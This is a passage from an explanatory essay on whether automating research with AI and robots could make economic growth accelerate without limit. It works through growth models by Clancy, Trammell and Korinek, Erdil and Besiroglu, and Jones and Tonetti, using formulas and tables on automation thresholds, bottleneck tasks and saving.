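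Kremer's fuller model explains why the loop might end itself. He drops the assumption that population adjusts immediately, because people can have only so many children. As the population grows, technology improves faster and faster, until population can no longer keep up and income per person starts to rise. Higher income speeds up population growth further at first, but slows it past a certain level. When wages rise, especially women's, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. Parents also choose to have fewer children and educate each for longer. The economist Oded Galor attributes much of that choice to technology, which increases the demand for skilled workers.

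While income per person stayed constant, 1% more output meant 1% more people, and so about 1% more potential inventors. After the transition, extra output raised incomes but not the population. *1960* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, plots how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling times had been shrinking on a trend that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century. The essay, subtitled "The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled", dates the end of that trend to 1960.

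A self-amplifying loop needs inventors who multiply when output rises, whether they are people in a farming society or machines.

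## Robot inventors paid for out of output

In the second version of Clancy's imaginary world, robots take over the inventing and people relax. Each step up the Kardashev scale still multiplies energy use by ten and takes twice as many inventor-years as the previous step, but it now also lets the economy build ten times as many robots.

Ten times as many inventors do twice the work in a fifth of the time. If the step to humanity's present level took a century, the next would take 20 years, the one after that 4 years, and the last step to a Type 1 civilisation about 10 months. The 20 further steps to a Type 3 civilisation would take less than three months in total. Clancy doesn't expect this to happen, since nothing can spread across a galaxy faster than light.

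The steps shrink so quickly that their total length is finite:

100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 1/5) = 125 years

Even with infinitely many steps, the world would finish climbing 25 years from now. This is a finite-time singularity.

The outcome depends on the robot multiple, the factor by which each step increases the number of robots the economy can afford. The table keeps the doubling of inventor-years and changes only this multiple. Clancy discusses a multiple of four and multiples below two.

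| Robots after each step | Step 1 (years) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All steps together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times as many | 100 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 | 125 |
| 4 times as many | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 200 |
| 2 times as many | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.5 times as many | 100 | 133 | 178 | 237 | no limit |

If the multiple is two, the world climbs one step a century, as it did with human inventors and a population growing by 0.7% a year. Growth accelerates if the multiple is higher and slows down if it is lower.

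Two of Clancy's simplifications make acceleration easy. His difficulty exponent is about 0.3, a tenth of the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy. He also uses a single number for technology, output and the stock of robots, so all three rise tenfold together. In a real economy these are separate quantities, and the result depends on how they are linked.

### An economy with three equations

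Davidson and colleagues analyse a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simplest form, with a single research sector, the economy needs three equations:

growth rate of technology = K^w ÷ A^β

output = A × K^(1−h) × L^h

yearly change in K = s × output − d × K

K is capital, the stock of all machines, and a fixed part of it is robot inventors. A is technology, and L is the number of workers, which stays constant. The economy saves a share s of its output to build machines, and a share d of existing machines wears out each year.

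The other two letters, w and h, describe how much of the work machines do. Machines' weight in research, w, is the percentage by which new ideas per year rise when there are 1% more machines. If machines do all the research and don't duplicate each other's work, w is 1. The weight of human work in production, h, is the percentage by which output rises when there are 1% more workers. At present h is about 0.6, the labour share (1 − α). If machines take over a fraction f of the work people now do in production, h falls to (1 − α) × (1 − f).

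The condition for acceleration takes three steps to derive, which essentially follow Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). Suppose that capital stays in proportion to output. The second equation then makes K proportional to A × K^(1−h), so K is proportional to A^(1/h). With h at 0.6, a 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to about 1.7% more machines. The rise is more than 1% because the extra output builds machines, which produce more output, some of which builds further machines.

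Putting this into the first equation gives:

growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(w/h − β)

Growth accelerates if this exponent is above zero. Written out in full, the condition is:

β × (1 − α) × (1 − f) < w

The left side combines two things that weaken the loop: the rising difficulty of invention and the need for human workers. The right side measures how strongly machines contribute to new ideas.

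Today's economy is far from meeting the condition. With β at 3.1, a labour share of 0.6 and no further automation of production, the left side is 1.86, while machines' weight in research is perhaps 0.1. That estimate is rough, but even a value several times higher would be far below 1.86.

### Why fully automated research isn't enough

If machines took over research completely, w would rise to 1, still well below 1.86. Technology would improve faster for a while, and the extra output would pay for more robot inventors, but the difficulty of invention would grow faster than the number of robots. With a constant population, growth would slow.

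On these numbers, growth accelerates only if machines do all of the research and also nearly half of the work that people now do in factories, shops, hospitals and offices, measured by what employers pay for it. This is because the left side falls below 1 only once f exceeds 1 − 1/1.86, or about 46%.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive the same threshold in a different way. They assume that AI can replace human workers, and find that growth accelerates only if the responsiveness of output to capital and the returns to research add up to more than one. With returns to research of 0.32, a 1% rise in capital has to raise output by more than 0.68%. In an economy where human work has a weight of 0.6, it raises output by only 0.4%. Automating 46% of that work brings the increase to about 0.68%.

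They treat this as a fairly easy condition to meet because they are considering AI that can do most or all kinds of work. If machines did everything, doubling the number of machines would double output, and the response would be 1%. The 46% looks much more demanding to someone imagining an AI that excels at science but can't do physical work such as stacking shelves.

If machines did all the work in production, the left side of the condition would be zero, so any weight in research above zero would be enough for growth to accelerate. With today's weight of about 0.1, growth would accelerate once machines had replaced 95% of the human work in production. With a weight of 0.5, the figure would be 73%. Full automation of research would not be enough on its own, because machines would still have to replace 46% of the human work in production.

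This threshold depends on the labour share as well as on β. Machines would need to take over 35% of human work in production if the labour share were 0.5, and 54% if it were 0.7. The assumption that robots don't duplicate each other's work matters less. Bloom and colleagues' alternative, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, lowers both sides of the condition and moves the threshold only to 48%.

### The same result on Clancy's staircase

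Calculating Clancy's steps with the real-world numbers makes it easier to see how far this is from his example. Each step is a tenfold rise in output, which also raises the number of robots tenfold. We need to find the ratio of the inventor-years each step takes to those the previous step took.

Without further automation of production, a tenfold rise in output requires technology to improve about fourfold (10^0.6), with more machines providing the rest. At a β of 3.1, that improvement makes the next step about 72 times as hard, so ten times as many robots need more than seven times as long to complete it.

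If machines take on half of the human work in production, technology only has to double during each step, because the machines contribute more of the increase in output. The next step then takes 8.5 times as many inventor-years as the previous one. With ten times as many robots, it takes slightly less time, so growth accelerates.

| Human work in production taken over by machines | Inventor-years compared with the previous step | Years for step 2 if step 1 takes 100 | Growth |
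| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 72 times | 724 | slows |
| 25% | 25 times | 248 | slows |
| 46% | 10 times | 100 | stays steady |
| 50% | 8.5 times | 85 | accelerates |
| 75% | 2.9 times | 29 | accelerates |
| 84% | 2 times | 20 | accelerates |

The last row matches Clancy's example, in which inventor-years double. That doubling fits the measured β only if machines do all of the research and also replace 84% of the human work in production.

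These figures are arithmetic, not forecasts. They assume that machines already do all the research, that β and the level of automation stay fixed from one step to the next, that the population is constant, and that robot inventors remain the same fraction of all machines. They also assume that capital keeps pace with output, and that abundant machine work can make up for scarce human work in production. The last assumption is optimistic, since some human tasks may limit output however much machine work is available.

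### What a loop that is too weak can still do

A loop that doesn't meet the condition still makes the economy richer. Trammell and Korinek consider a simpler economy, in which output rises only in proportion to technology and the number of workers. If research is fully automated and the returns to research are one third, the loop can't sustain growth by itself. But if the population grows, automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it. With 1% population growth, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of about 0.33%.

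The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of those chips had been doubling about every ten months.

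Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US output, so there is also plenty of room to spend more. Research effort could rise steeply for some time before the loop's weakness began to show. The extra researchers might use that time to invent machines that can do more of the work in production. Automated research could then lead to accelerating growth indirectly, by bringing the economy closer to the 46% threshold.

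Firms would also have a growing incentive to use such machines. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, a robot that can do human work is technically possible from the start but too expensive to be worth building. Ordinary technological progress raises wages while the cost of the robot stays the same. Eventually firms earn more by buying robots than by buying equipment for human workers. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would probably come at some point even if robots never got cheaper, as long as wages kept rising.

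### Depreciation and a faulty proof

The derivation above assumed that capital stays in proportion to output, which is true when growth is steady but not when it accelerates. In an economy that saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year, the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output if capital grows by 3% a year. At a growth rate of 15% it is worth one year of output, and at 35% only half a year. Because capital falls further behind output as growth speeds up, one might worry that the acceleration would stop itself.

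It doesn't, but proving this rigorously took some work. Aghion and colleagues stated the condition for a singularity as "Example 3" in their 2019 chapter, for an economy where machines do some of the tasks in both production and research. The condition was right, but Philip Trammell found an error in their proof and wrote a correct one.

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, still suspected there was a neater argument, and he had long wanted to test AI models on the problem. In December 2025 he gave it to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. He published the response in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) and called it elegant.

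The proof begins by replacing capital with k = K^h and technology with a = A^β. Diminishing returns make the original equations awkward, because the growth of each stock depends on its own size as well as on the other's. After the replacement, and leaving wear aside, each depends only on the other:

yearly change in k is proportional to a^(1/β)

yearly change in a is proportional to k^(w/h)

Combining the two shows that once a is large, it rises each year by at least a constant times a^p, where p = m(n + 1) ÷ (m + 1), m = w/h and n = 1/β. A quantity that grows like this becomes infinite in finite time if p is above one. p is above one exactly when m × n is above one, which means w is greater than β × h, the same condition that the shortcut gave.

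High depreciation can delay the acceleration but can't prevent it. Wear removes a fixed percentage of the machines each year, while technology in this model never wears out and keeps improving. Better technology eventually raises investment so much that losing a fixed percentage of the machines hardly matters.

The lag in capital does make the acceleration gentler. If machines did all the research and half of the human work in production, and capital kept pace with output, each tenfold step would take 15% less time than the one before. With a constant saving rate, each step takes only about 4% less time once growth is so fast that depreciation is negligible. If machines do three quarters of the human work in production, the reduction in time per step falls from 71% to about 23%. The model still ends in a singularity, but the table's step lengths are too short for an economy that is already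 growing very fast.

Jones's note includes a numerical example in which machines do half of the tasks in production and half of those in research. It assumes that a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. With a difficulty exponent of 0.5, the product m × n is 2 and growth accelerates. If the exponent is 3.1 and nothing else changes, the product falls to about 0.3 and growth slows.

### Whether people would keep saving

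The loop also requires people to go on investing. They might instead respond to sudden riches by consuming more and building fewer machines.

Trammell and Korinek argue that a falling saving rate couldn't stop the acceleration under the usual assumptions about how people plan. They consider an economy where machines can do all the work in production and keep getting better at building more machines. The interest rate equals the return on a machine, so it keeps rising. A higher interest rate rewards people for postponing consumption, and in the standard model they choose a path on which their consumption grows at this rate:

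growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) ÷ dislike of uneven consumption

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future. The last term measures how fast extra consumption loses its value to a person who already has a lot. If impatience is 1% and the last term is 2, an interest rate of 5% leads people to plan for consumption growth of 2% a year. At an interest rate of 21% they plan for 10%, and at 101% for 50%. To carry out such a plan, people must leave a great deal of money invested. So as long as the last term stays within some limit, consumption growth rises without limit if the interest rate does.

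The argument fails if the last term rises so fast as people get richer that they will no longer wait even for enormous returns. This could happen, since someone who already has everything she wants may see little point in having a thousand times more later. But this effect must be strong to stop the acceleration, because a dislike of uneven consumption that is merely high only slows it.

Saving also depends on who owns the machines. Automation shifts income from wages to capital, which would raise saving because people who live mainly off capital currently save more than people who live mainly off wages. In other models that Trammell and Korinek review, the shift lowers saving because most of the capital belongs to retired people who want to spend it soon.

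The required saving rate may not be unusual if AI can do human work cheaply. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy with no technological progress that invests in ordinary capital and digital workers. They estimate that the hardware for an AI that does one person's work would cost about $15,000 if its software were as efficient as the brain. The economy could then grow by more than 30% a year with a saving rate of about 20%, which is normal for a Western country. If the AI cost twice as much, the required rate would be about 32%. They find that growth falls only slightly if new AI workers arrive a few years after the investment.

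Saving alone doesn't guarantee that the money goes to inventors. Firms pay for research because a successful invention earns profits until a better one replaces it. When inventions arrive faster, each one is profitable for a shorter time, so firms have less reason to fund research. Trammell and Korinek point out that in some growth models this keeps the growth rate down even when machines do all the research. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, partial automation of research lowers growth. Invention in that model has two stages, and AI speeds up only one of them. This shortens the profitable life of inventions from the other stage, so firms invest less in it.

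The three-equation economy leaves this out by assuming that a fixed share of the machines always does research. A government could keep research going when private firms wouldn't, but then the loop would depend on policy as well as technology.

### Whether machines would face the same difficulty

The 46% threshold uses a β measured on human researchers. That β may partly reflect a decline in the researchers themselves, which robots need not share.

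Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the share of the US labour force working in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers were on average less able. A count of researchers then overstates how much research effort grew. Comparing that count with the growth in technology makes invention look harder than it was.

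One estimate of this effect comes from a model in which people differ in ability and choose whether to go to college and whether to become researchers. Research ability can't be observed directly, so it is inferred from earnings. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the borderline of the profession are less able than its average member. The spread of researchers' earnings has also widened since 1960, as one would expect if a wider range of people had entered.

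They conclude that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. Most of the fall comes from the expansion of college education, which enlarged the pool researchers are drawn from. The share of graduates who become researchers also fell, which slightly offset the decline in ability. Accounting for this decline makes the long-run growth rate predicted by standard models 1.85 times as high.

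This would greatly change the 46% result. Trammell and Korinek report that the returns to research in Ekerdt and Wu's estimates are about three fifths, instead of one third, after removing the effect of declining ability. With λ = 1, β is then about 1.7, and the left side of the condition is 1.7 × 0.6, or almost exactly 1. Fully automated research would therefore put the economy right at the threshold without any further automation of production.

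The lower β may well be the right one for robots, because an economy can double its robot inventors by making more copies of the best one, whereas to double its human researchers it has to recruit people who had been doing something else.

Earnings are limited evidence for a decline as large as 49%, however. The evidence from people changing jobs covers only recent decades, and the estimate for earlier years relies on an assumption about the shape of the ability distribution. Earnings may also have spread out for reasons unrelated to ability.

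Other evidence supports this. A Danish study cited by Ekerdt and Wu found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when Denmark expanded its PhD programmes. A newer appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026) compares two generations of Americans who took the same aptitude test. Those who became scientists or engineers had lower and more widely spread scores in the later generation, while other workers' scores showed no such change.

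The appendix also compares inventors by the decade of their first US patent. Those who started in the 2010s collected about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the gap needn't reflect ability, because inventors might now gain less from each year of experience as the burden of knowledge grows.

Trammell and Korinek give two more reasons why research might be easier to scale up with robots than with people. First, a larger budget for human research buys more separate brains, which exchange information slowly, while a larger budget for machines can also buy bigger and better-connected ones, so the output of ideas might rise more steeply with spending. Second, if many discoveries come from combining existing ideas, research may get harder partly because a human brain can consider only so many ideas together.

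But robots could also face a difficulty that isn't reflected in the β measured on people. Some knowledge comes from using a technology in practice, and even a large number of virtual researchers might run short of it unless the rest of the economy grew too. AI models have so far learned much of what they know from the internet, which Trammell and Korinek describe as a vast pool of data built up beforehand. Future progress may depend more on recording what people learn at work. In that case, the scarce input into research would grow with output, however quickly the number of robot inventors rose.

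## Robots that can do only some of the work of invention

Machines have been taking over parts of invention for decades. Word processors replaced some typesetting, statistical packages replaced hand calculations, and search engines saved researchers from walking through library stacks. So in the third version of his imaginary world, Clancy has robots take over the work of invention gradually. Growth becomes faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating unless the robots eventually take over all of the work.

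### A step every 23 years

Clancy divides invention into a very large number of tasks, from reading the literature to bringing a product to market. He assumes that every task is essential, so doing more of one can't make up for skipping another. Each year, robots take over 2.3% of the tasks that people still do. After a century, people do only 10% of the tasks they started with, but there are always some left.

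As before, the population grows by 0.7% a year and each step takes twice as much work as the last, but now the work doubles for every task separately. Robots finish their tasks more and more quickly, but a step isn't complete until people have finished theirs. Clancy compares this to a class project where nobody may leave until everyone is done.

The length of a step therefore depends on how fast the number of people per remaining task grows. Suppose 1,000 inventors share 1,000 tasks. A year later, robots have taken over 23 tasks and the population has grown by 7, so 1,007 people share 977 tasks, or 3% more people per task. At this rate, the number of people on each task doubles every 23 years. Each step needs twice as much work on each task, so it takes 23 years.

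A step takes 23 years whether robots do 1% of the work or 99%. If only 100 of the 1,000 tasks remain, robots take on 2.3 of them in the next year, and the number of people per remaining task again rises by 3%. The table shows what happens if the pace of automation or population growth changes.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Population growth | Years per step in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
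| 0% | 0.7% | 100 |
| 2.3% | 0.7% | 23 |
| 4.6% | 0.7% | 13 |
| 2.3% | 0% | 30 |
| 2.3% | −1% | 53 |

The last row shows a way out of the "Empty Planet" scenario. As long as robots take over tasks faster than the population shrinks, the number of people per remaining task keeps rising and technology keeps improving.

A change in the pace of automation takes time to have its full effect. If robots suddenly began taking over 2.3% of tasks a year in a world where each step had taken a century, the next four steps would take about 56, 32, 27 and 25 years. For about a century, this would look like accelerating growth.

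The result changes at 100%, when robots can do the last task. Invention then no longer has to wait for people, and the steps shrink as they did in the fully automated case.

Clancy thinks the computer age fits the idea that the pace of automation matters more than its level, because machines took over one research task after another while growth stayed steady or slowed. The same history would also fit if computers haven't helped research very much.

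### When more of one task can make up for less of another

The most important assumption is that every task is essential. Clancy gives the example of robots that can analyse data but can't run experiments. If researchers could make just as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, the result would be much the same as if robots could do everything. He thinks a large subset of research tasks are bottlenecks, but he doesn't measure this.

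The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In Clancy's world it is zero. Aghion and colleagues allow for other values. If robots do a fraction f of the research tasks, and robots and people each spread their work evenly over their own tasks, the standard formula is:

research effort = [f × m^ρ + (1 − f) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

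Here m is the robot labour on each automated task and h is the human labour on each remaining one. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so m^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of robots grows. Research effort then depends only on the human term.

The next table shows research effort, as a multiple of its starting level, in an economy where robots do half of the research tasks. Every task starts with the same amount of labour, and human labour stays fixed.

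| σ | 10 times as many robots | 100 times as many | No limit on robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

At a σ of exactly one, 1% more robots always raises research effort by f%, here 0.5%. The three-equation economy assumed this by giving machines a fixed weight, w, in research. The level of automation then matters a great deal because it sets the strength of the feedback loop. When σ is above one, machines' weight rises towards one as they multiply, and the economy ends up behaving as if robots could do all the research, even though they can only ever do half the tasks. When σ is below one, the weight falls towards zero, and the loop fades unless robots keep taking over more tasks.

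If they do keep taking over tasks, and robots are so abundant that automated tasks never cause delays, the formula gives:

growth of research effort = population growth + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that robots take over each year. With σ at zero, research effort grows by Clancy's 0.7% + 2.3% = 3% a year. With σ at 0.3, it grows by 4.0% a year and a step takes 17 years. With σ at 0.5, it grows by 5.3% a year and a step takes 13 years. Growth is faster at a higher σ because slow tasks hold back research less when other tasks can partly make up for them. But as long as σ stays below one and the automation rate is constant, growth remains steady.

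The level of automation still affects how advanced the economy becomes. Suppose unlimited robots take over 90% of research tasks, automation then stops, and the human researchers all move to the remaining 10%. With σ at 0.3, the same people achieve 27 times as much effective research. If the returns to research are one third, technology eventually reaches three times the level it would otherwise have reached. If robots take over 99% of the tasks, effective research rises about 720-fold and technology eventually rises ninefold. At 1.3% growth a year, a ninefold improvement takes about 170 years. So partial automation might not make growth accelerate forever, but it could still produce a lot of progress in a short time.

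### Better tools for human researchers

AI may also remain a tool that only makes human researchers more productive. Once every researcher has one, buying more copies achieves nothing, whereas an economy can keep adding robot inventors.

A tool that doubles what each researcher can do has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, so it raises growth only temporarily. A tool that keeps improving can keep growth higher. It can also create a feedback loop if better technology leads to better tools. But with returns to research of one third, growth accelerates only if each 1% rise in technology makes researchers more than 3% more productive.

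Partial automation and tools are often the same thing. A program that reads medical scans automates one task, and it is also a tool for the radiologist, who does many others. Jones recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones thinks automating even 75% of the tasks in a job can raise wages, because it makes people's work on the remaining tasks more valuable. Wages fall once machines can do every task in a job, as he expects for Uber drivers.

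Research has the same structure. Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The economist Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote Aghion and colleagues' chapter, models this problem in terms of a research budget. The benefit of AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, connects his argument to Baumol's cost disease, in which activities that are hard to improve absorb a growing share of spending, as live music has done compared with recorded music. If AI makes only some steps of research cheap, researchers end up spending most of their money and time on the steps that are hard to improve.

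One advantage of thinking in terms of budgets is that people can observe spending, whereas nobody can easily count tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple formula for what happens when machines become infinitely good at some set of tasks and nothing else changes:

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that used to go to those tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so with σ at 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of output, the gain would be a little under 20%. If tasks substituted for each other more easily, with σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

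The formula implies that AI with infinite ability at tasks that now account for half of research spending would raise research effort by 35% if σ is 0.3, and double it if σ is 0.5. These figures don't count the work displaced researchers could do on the remaining tasks. If people had been doing all of the research and the displaced researchers moved to the remaining half, each remaining task would have twice as many people. With σ at 0.3, research effort would then rise to 2.7 times its old level, rather than 1.35 times. The remaining tasks are a much less severe bottleneck when people can move to them, though retraining a statistician to run a chemistry laboratory takes time.

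### How much past automation contributed

Nobody can observe an economy where robots do nearly all the inventing, but people have been automating ordinary production for centuries. Jones and Tonetti use the history of that automation to estimate how important weak links are, then project it forward.

They describe the US economy as a fixed list of tasks. Machines or people can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. They treat a new technology as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The tasks are hard to substitute for each other, with σ at 0.3.

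That value comes from studies of how easily machines replace workers in general. A review of many studies finds an average elasticity of about 0.3, while two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. All these figures should be too high for σ itself, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of US private business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, we would expect its share to have risen.

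Official statistics record output, labour, capital and how income is divided between labour and capital, but not which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore used Deep Research, a version of ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. It listed the essential tasks in each sector and estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

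With these figures, Jones and Tonetti can divide productivity growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline improvement + machines' share of income × how much faster machines improve than people

For private business since 1950, this works out as 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, so almost all the growth came from machines improving. The baseline of −0.1% includes people getting better at their tasks and anything that improves all tasks equally. It is close to zero because the data already exclude the effect of more schooling, and a graduate without a computer probably isn't much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

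Machines could contribute this much only because firms kept giving them new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had frozen the list of automated tasks in 1950. The machines would still have improved, but only at tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income fell to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%. With so little spent on those tasks, making them even cheaper would have added little to growth.

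The estimated effects are smaller for individual sectors, partly because the data for most of them begin only in 1987, so the freeze starts then too. The loss is 57% of productivity growth for motor vehicles, 50% for retail and for software, and 20% for computers.

The 87% depends on what "due to automation" means. A firm switches a task from people to machines when both cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves. If "due to automation" covers only the switch and not the later improvement, automation contributed zero.

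The result also depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half that estimate, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1 points, and the explanation of past growth fails. In an earlier draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The choice of σ also matters, though less. At 0.1 the freeze removes at least 57% of growth, and at 0.5 it removes 134%, which means productivity would have fallen.

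The main estimate has changed between versions. In January, it was that the freeze would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a February talk by the same authors, puts automation's contribution at around half. The 87% figure comes from a draft dated 29 March, which is still marked preliminary. The claim that weak links made continued automation important seems more reliable than any of these percentages.

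### Two projections

Jones and Tonetti then add an idea production function, setting the returns to research at one third, as Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In one run of the model, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In a second run, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

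| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy like the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Outcome | very slow acceleration | infinite income around 2060 |

If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. With the loop's strength at 0.95, just below the threshold of one, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, which depends on population growth:

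steady growth = population growth × strength ÷ (1 − strength)

With population growth of 1%, this gives an eventual growth rate of 19% a year, but growth would reach only 2.5% after half a century. The eventual rate isn't a reliable prediction, because a strength of 0.90 would lower it to 9% and any strength above 1 would remove the limit. The slow start doesn't depend on such small differences.

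These figures assume that the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks. Using past patterns, they find the paths almost impossible to tell apart for the next 75 years, so economists could learn very little from the growth rate alone about whether the last few tasks were automatable.

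The fast projection shows that weak links slow an explosion more easily than they prevent one. Its feedback loop is twice as strong as an explosion requires, yet the model takes about 40 years to reach infinite income because the remaining human tasks limit output until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

Later versions of the fast projection show faster growth. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls this projection "Moore's Law Everywhere" and shows growth reaching 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July blog post about a talk by Jones and the accompanying paper, dates the 13% growth to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2. The slower projection has hardly changed.

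In the model, research uses the same mixture of machines and people as the rest of the economy, so automation proceeds equally fast in both. This limits the model's use for studying robot inventors, because its projections don't cover the case that many people in AI expect, in which machines take over research well before they take over jobs like plumbing.

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects faster automation than it assumes. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient overnight or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that by 2040 the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year. On this view σ matters little, because it limits growth only while people are the weak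 links, though other weak links, such as energy, would remain.

The post's best point is that the data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they can hardly reflect recent AI. Its case for 2030 is weaker, because it assumes that the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, will carry over to physical work. The post cites two papers on robot dexterity in support, but a robot that can handle objects skilfully in a demonstration is still a long way from doing an electrician's job at lower cost.

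### How fast the remaining human tasks must disappear

Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Growth is steady in Clancy's model because robots take over a constant 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, however abundant robots become. If robots take over the remaining tasks faster as they multiply, research effort can keep up with the number of robots even though σ is below one.

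The research effort formula shows how fast this has to be. Suppose σ is 0.5 and robot labour per person quadruples. If the ratio of human to automated tasks halves at the same time, each remaining human task falls twice as far behind the automated ones in the labour it gets. But there are also only half as many human tasks for each automated one, so the two effects cancel out, and people hold research back no more than they did before. In general, the balance holds if:

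yearly fall in the ratio of human to automated tasks = (1 − σ) × yearly growth of robot labour per person

If σ is 0.5 and robot labour per person grows by 40% a year, the ratio has to fall by 20% a year. If σ is 0.3, it has to fall by 28% a year, and if σ is 0.75, by 10%. These rates are continuously compounded, so growth of 40% a year is about a 55-fold increase in a decade.

The table compares this with automation at Clancy's pace. In both economies, robots start by doing half of the research tasks, and the amounts of robot and human labour start equal. The number of people stays constant, σ is 0.5, and research effort starts at 1.

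| Year | Robot labour per person | Human share of tasks, fast automation | Research effort | Human share of tasks, Clancy's pace | Research effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 55 | 12% | 18 | 40% | 3 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 1.8% | 770 | 32% | 5 |
| 30 | 160,000 | 0.25% | 41,000 | 25% | 8 |

With fast automation, research effort eventually grows as quickly as robot labour, as it would if robots did everything, even though people are always needed. Whether this faster research makes growth accelerate still depends on how hard invention gets. At Clancy's pace of automation, almost all of the additional robots are wasted.

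A fall of 20% a year is very fast by historical standards. In Jones and Tonetti's data for private business, there were about two human tasks for every automated one in 1950 and about one for every four in 2023, so the ratio fell by about 3% a year. With σ at 0.3, that decline is fast enough to keep up with robot labour per person growing by about 4% a year, a tenth of the rate in the example.

But automation could go faster than it has in the past. Firms automate a task when machines become cheaper at it than people, so faster progress in machines should speed up automation. The computer industry gives some support for this, since machines there took over 4.2% of the remaining human tasks a year, compared with 1.7% in private business as a whole. In the model, machines' share of income stays constant when automation keeps pace with progress in machines, and falls when human tasks become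 a tighter bottleneck. In private business that share was 35% in 1950 and 42% in 2023, so by this measure automation kept pace. The falling share of income paid to computers suggests that it didn't do so everywhere.

The same calculation applies to any input that grows more slowly than robot labour. In AI research, that input may be computing power for experiments, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses. If so, automating the last human task wouldn't remove the bottleneck.

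The required pace of automation probably gets harder to maintain as fewer tasks remain, because firms tend to automate the tasks best suited to machines first. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. More than twenty years later, people still do most of the driving.

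## Automated research on software, chips and everything else

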